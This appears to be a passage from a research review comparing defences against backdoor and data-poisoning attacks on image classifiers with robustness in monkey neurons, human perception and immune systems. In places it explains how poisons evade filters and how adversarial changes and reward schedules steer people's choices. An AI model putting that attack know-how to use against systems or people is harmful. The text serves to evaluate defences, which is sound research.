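The most important limit on filtering training data is that poisoned examples can look natural, even without cryptography. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the correct label, "cat". Every poisoned picture was a plausible photograph of a cat in a hat, but networks trained on them tended to classify other things as cats when a hat was added. They also found a natural trojan, which is a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a standard ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball".

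NIST's taxonomy concludes that any defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. Some filters assume that poisoned and clean images form separate clusters inside the network, and the Adap-Blend attack can evade them. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned images make the model perform worse on clean ones.

Voting schemes such as DPA also assume that the model can do its job using features that appear in many training images. An unusual road sign that appears in only 20 photographs reaches at most 20 of DPA's 50 parts, so most of the networks have never seen it and will probably outvote those that have. DPA cannot distinguish 20 genuine photographs from 20 poisons, and it protects against the poisons by limiting the influence of both.

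Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one more image with that feature to the training set changes the model's output on such images. If some natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, so they see no reason for a defence to single out the planted one. They demonstrated the measure by training 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, but their practical detector uses an approximation of it.

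| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | An efficient test that can clear any model from an untrusted trainer | Supervising the training and its random numbers, or weakening backdoors without finding them |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | A reliable test, even with unlimited computing, for one class of deep networks | Detecting backdoors in other networks or planted by other means |
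| Kaneko | Backdoors planted through labels that are easy to install but hard to reconstruct from examples | Backdoors that go unnoticed because the defender has no examples |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | A filter that separates poison from natural features without any assumptions | Filters with stated assumptions, and votes that limit the influence of every image |

### A floor for biologically inspired defences

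Designers of an immune-inspired filter can use a certificate as a minimum standard. On CIFAR-10 with nine added images, DPA guarantees 50% accuracy after little more than an hour of training. A filter that scores below 50% under an attack of that size is worse than DPA in the worst case, though it may offer something else, such as higher clean accuracy. A score of 65% is less conclusive, because a better attack might bring it below 50%. Testers can learn more by running the same attacks on DPA, which will usually score above its guarantee.

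DPA guarantees nothing on CIFAR-10 at 500 poisons, so a filter might do much better there, but only adaptive attacks can show whether it does. A nearest-neighbour classifier with trusted features is a more demanding baseline at that level. It also suits systems like RAILS, because the comparison shows whether cloning and mutation improve results enough to justify giving up the classifier's simple guarantee.

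Stating an assumption precisely can make a proof possible. Suppose designers assume that every genuine kind of road sign appears in at least 50 training photographs and that the attacker can add no more than 30. A detector that checks each image's 30th-nearest neighbour could remove any poisons that form their own group without removing the rarest genuine signs. It would still miss poisons hidden among genuine images. A tester could check the first part of the assumption by counting the kinds of sign that appear fewer than 50 times in trusted data.

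## Measurements on living brains and immune systems

Some designers argue that their defence deserves confidence because the mechanism they copied already works in living things, which is neither a test nor a proof. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020), for instance, calls biological systems "naturally robust". Researchers have checked this by attacking monkeys' neurons and people's perception and learning. For immune systems, the attacks come from viruses.

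### Attacks on a monkey's neurons

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. Neurons there correspond loosely to the units in a network's last layer before its decision. The team used 21 recording sites and repeated four steps over six days:

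1. Take an adversarially trained network and fit it to predict how strongly each site responds to a picture.
2. Run PGD on this model to find small changes that should raise or lower one site's response as far as possible.
3. Show the monkey the original and altered pictures for a tenth of a second each, and count the nerve impulses.
4. Retrain the model on the results.

They measured the size of a change by squaring the change in every colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adding up the squares and taking the square root. Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1.73. The team tested sizes from 1 to 10. When people compared two pictures that might differ by a change of size 1, they were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

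The sensitivity of site i to changes of size ε is

$$\tilde s_i(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

where r is the response, x a picture, δ the change and σ the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary pictures. Dividing by σ makes neurons comparable with artificial units, which have no natural scale.

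Guo and colleagues found that units in a standard network were about ten times as sensitive to attack as the neurons. But units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons, although nothing in those networks' training came from biology. A better attack would probably widen the gap between the neurons and the adversarially trained units. Guo and colleagues attacked the neurons through an imperfect model, so the neurons' true sensitivity can only be higher than they measured. They attacked the networks with full gradients and 100 random starts, which leaves less room for improvement.

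Guo and colleagues also altered pictures from the category that a site responded to least. On average, a change of size 4.0 made the site respond as strongly as it did to its preferred category. At size 10, the sites fired about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for their preferred pictures. Random noise of the same size had much less effect, which they say is why neuroscientists had underestimated how sensitive these neurons are.

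The study is limited because it covers only 21 sites and the monkey did not have to identify anything. Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain may correct the errors by combining many neurons.

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to three monkeys and to groups of about ten sites. The team chose a pattern of activity in advance and altered pictures to produce it. The average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal activity, more than twice the unintended shift. The pictures looked almost unchanged, but the team did not test whether the monkeys saw them differently.

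### Small changes shown to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, built adversarial examples against ten networks at once and tested them on 38 people. They gave each network an initial layer that blurred the picture as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Participants saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing noise, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. The attack changed pixels by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, enough for people to notice.

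Visible noise could cause mistakes just by spoiling the picture, so the team added two controls. In one, they turned the attack pattern upside down before adding it. In the other, people had to label a picture as a cat or a dog when it showed neither, such as an aeroplane altered so that the networks classified it as a dog. They chose the attacker's class more than half the time.

The attack also caused more errors than the upside-down pattern. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) in a 38-person experiment of this design. When 50 other people sorted cats from dogs without a time limit, their error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control. Some of the effect may therefore come from the pattern covering useful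 details.

Veerabadran and colleagues then tried changes of 2 to 16 brightness steps with unlimited viewing time. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same picture. For example, both might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and the participant had to pick the more cat-like one. At the smallest change, people picked the copy altered towards the category they were asked about on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A network that was not used to build the attack did so on 85.3%.

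This kind of bias is much weaker than a misclassification. People asked to name a single altered picture made few errors, even at 16 steps. An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of pictures and answer options.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a far larger effect when they used adversarially trained networks to design the changes. Participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories. With changes of size 30 on Guo's scale, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original picture. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time. Changes of the same size designed on a standard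 network had almost no effect, so a tester who used only that network would have concluded that people were robust.

The table puts the experiments on Guo's scale, for pictures 224 pixels wide.

| Experiment | Size of change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, people | 1 | Detected it 51% of the time (guessing gives 50%) |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, people | Up to 3 | Followed the attack on 52% of trials (guessing gives 50%) |
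| Guo and colleagues, monkey neurons | 4 | Responded to a least-preferred picture as to a favourite |
| Gaziv and colleagues (2023), people | 30 | About 90% of answers changed |
| Elsayed and colleagues, people | Up to 49 | 4–9 points more errors than the control, in the 38-person experiment |

Researchers disagree about whether a size of 30 is small. Guo and colleagues point out that above about 20, an attacker could fool people by pasting in another object. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by 130 on this scale. Because the scale adds up squared differences, a change of size 30 is enough to replace about 5% of a picture (30² ÷ 130²), or a patch of roughly 50 by 50 pixels. Someone who answers "frog" after an attacker has pasted in a frog is not mistaken. However, people began to choose the attacker's category more than 10% of the time at a size of about 9, where this objection is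 weaker.

### Steering people while they learn

All of those experiments correspond to evasion. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) came closer to poisoning, because its adversary controlled the feedback from which people learned. A participant repeatedly chose one of two squares and saw a smiley face if the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would earn a reward. It tried to make the participant prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task.

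Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a small network to the choices of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary, then trained the adversary against that network, because training it on people would have taken too long. During the experiment, the network tracked each participant's choices, and the adversary used the network's predictions to place the next rewards.

The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The adversary mostly placed the other square's rewards on trials when the participant was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unseen.

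The adversary was much more effective when it was built for the learner it attacked. The one built for people got the fitted network to choose the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for one built for Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm.

In a second task, the adversary could not watch the participant and adjust, which made it more like most data poisoners. Participants pressed a key for a common signal and did not press it for a rare one, and the adversary could only choose the order of the signals. Out of 350 trials, errors rose from 9.5 with a random order to 11.7 with the adversary's order.

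People vary widely around the averages. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied the same two kinds of task and classed 36% of subjects as resistant. Subjects' behaviour before the manipulation partly predicted who would be susceptible.

Dezfouli and colleagues measured choices while the manipulated rewards were still arriving. A poisoner needs the damage to last after training ends, so a closer match to poisoning would be an experiment that teaches people from doctored examples and tests them later on clean ones. In similar work, *L-WISE* (2024) helped people learn new categories by using a network to select and enhance the training pictures.

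### Immune escape and autoimmunity

Immune systems face attackers that adapt without planning. A virus mutates as it spreads, and mutants that avoid the antibodies in people's blood infect more people.

The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus appeared in late 2021 with many mutations in its spike, the surface protein that protective antibodies bind to. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Omicron escapes the majority of existing SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies*, reported that most of these antibodies no longer stopped it. Li, Lou and Fan (2022), in *SARS-CoV-2 variant Omicron*, list five antibody drugs that failed against Omicron and one, sotrovimab, that still worked. Serum from people with two vaccine doses also failed, but plasma from people who had recovered from infection and been vaccinated remained effective. These were laboratory tests of antibodies alone, and other parts of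 the immune system still protected many people from severe illness.

People who caught Omicron made new antibodies, and the virus then mutated again. *Evolution of antibody immunity following Omicron BA.1 breakthrough infection* describes a test of some of these antibodies against every possible single amino acid change in the part of the spike protein they bind. Changes at positions 460 and 486 weakened the binding of one common type of antibody. Newer variants, including XBB, already had mutations at both positions.

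An antibody that works against many existing viruses can still be easy to escape. *A pseudovirus system enables deep mutational scanning of the full SARS-CoV-2 spike* reports on two antibodies that neutralise a wide range of related coronaviruses, but some Omicron sub-variants have mutations that let them escape almost completely. Similarly, a filter that catches many held-out poisons may still miss one designed to evade it.

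The immune system also produces false positives. As immune cells called T-cells mature, the body removes most of those that react strongly to its own proteins, a step that negative-selection algorithms copy. Some self-reactive cells survive. In type 1 diabetes, immune cells destroy the cells in the pancreas that make insulin, and in multiple sclerosis they attack the insulation around nerve fibres. An immune-inspired filter makes the equivalent mistake when it discards every photograph of a rare but genuine road sign.

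Natural selection depends on how many offspring organisms leave, so these failures can persist even though some individuals die of infection or autoimmune disease. A claim of robust accuracy has to meet a stricter standard, because every successful attack counts against it.

### Attacking a brain without its gradients

None of the experiments on brains was a white-box test. An attacker would need to know the strength of every relevant connection and how each cell responds to compute a gradient through a brain, and nobody has this information for a monkey or a person. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) studies what may be the closest approach so far, a model built from the wiring diagram of a fly's visual system. An attacker can compute exact gradients for such a model, but they only approximate the fly's.

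Researchers therefore attack a stand-in and hope that the result carries over. In their 2025 monkey study, Gaziv and colleagues estimated how much precision this loses by simulating a monkey with units from the same network as the stand-in. Even when they fitted the stand-in with as much data as ImageNet contains, the attack was only a fifth as precise as predicted. When the target is a real monkey, the stand-in also differs from the brain in structure.

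Adversarially trained networks are the best stand-ins for human vision in several of these studies, but they still differ from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of such networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time, and none did clearly better than the others. The lack of a clear winner is more informative than the 50% average, which was guaranteed because every choice matched exactly one network in the pair. On the same pictures, 17 other robust networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

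An attacker can also learn from the subject's answers instead of using a stand-in, as in a black-box attack. *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* describes monkeys trained to report when researchers had stimulated their brains. A program altered pictures at random and further developed those that caused false reports. This took tens of thousands of trials, more than most human volunteers would sit through.

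All these attacks are indirect, so a figure such as the 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues measured is only a lower bound on how vulnerable people are.

### Biological origin as evidence

Biological mechanisms are worth trying. The monkey's neurons were far less sensitive than units in a standard network. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports that training networks to match activity from seven successive areas of the human visual system made them more robust to attack, with gains that followed the order of the areas.

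These results do not justify a weaker test for biologically inspired defences. A designer copies only one mechanism from an organism, and the robustness may depend on the parts left out. The defences modelled on nerve cells and eye movements also had a plausible biological basis, but they failed independent tests. Brains evolved without facing anyone who could calculate the most harmful change to every pixel, and the mouse B-cells behind RAILS faced no adversary either.

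A designer who borrows a biological mechanism should also test whether the biology matters. Suppose a network becomes more robust when trained to match recordings of brain responses to pictures. The designer could train a second network on the same recordings, but with each response paired with the wrong picture. If the second network resists adaptive attacks equally well, the improvement did not come from how the brain responds to each picture.
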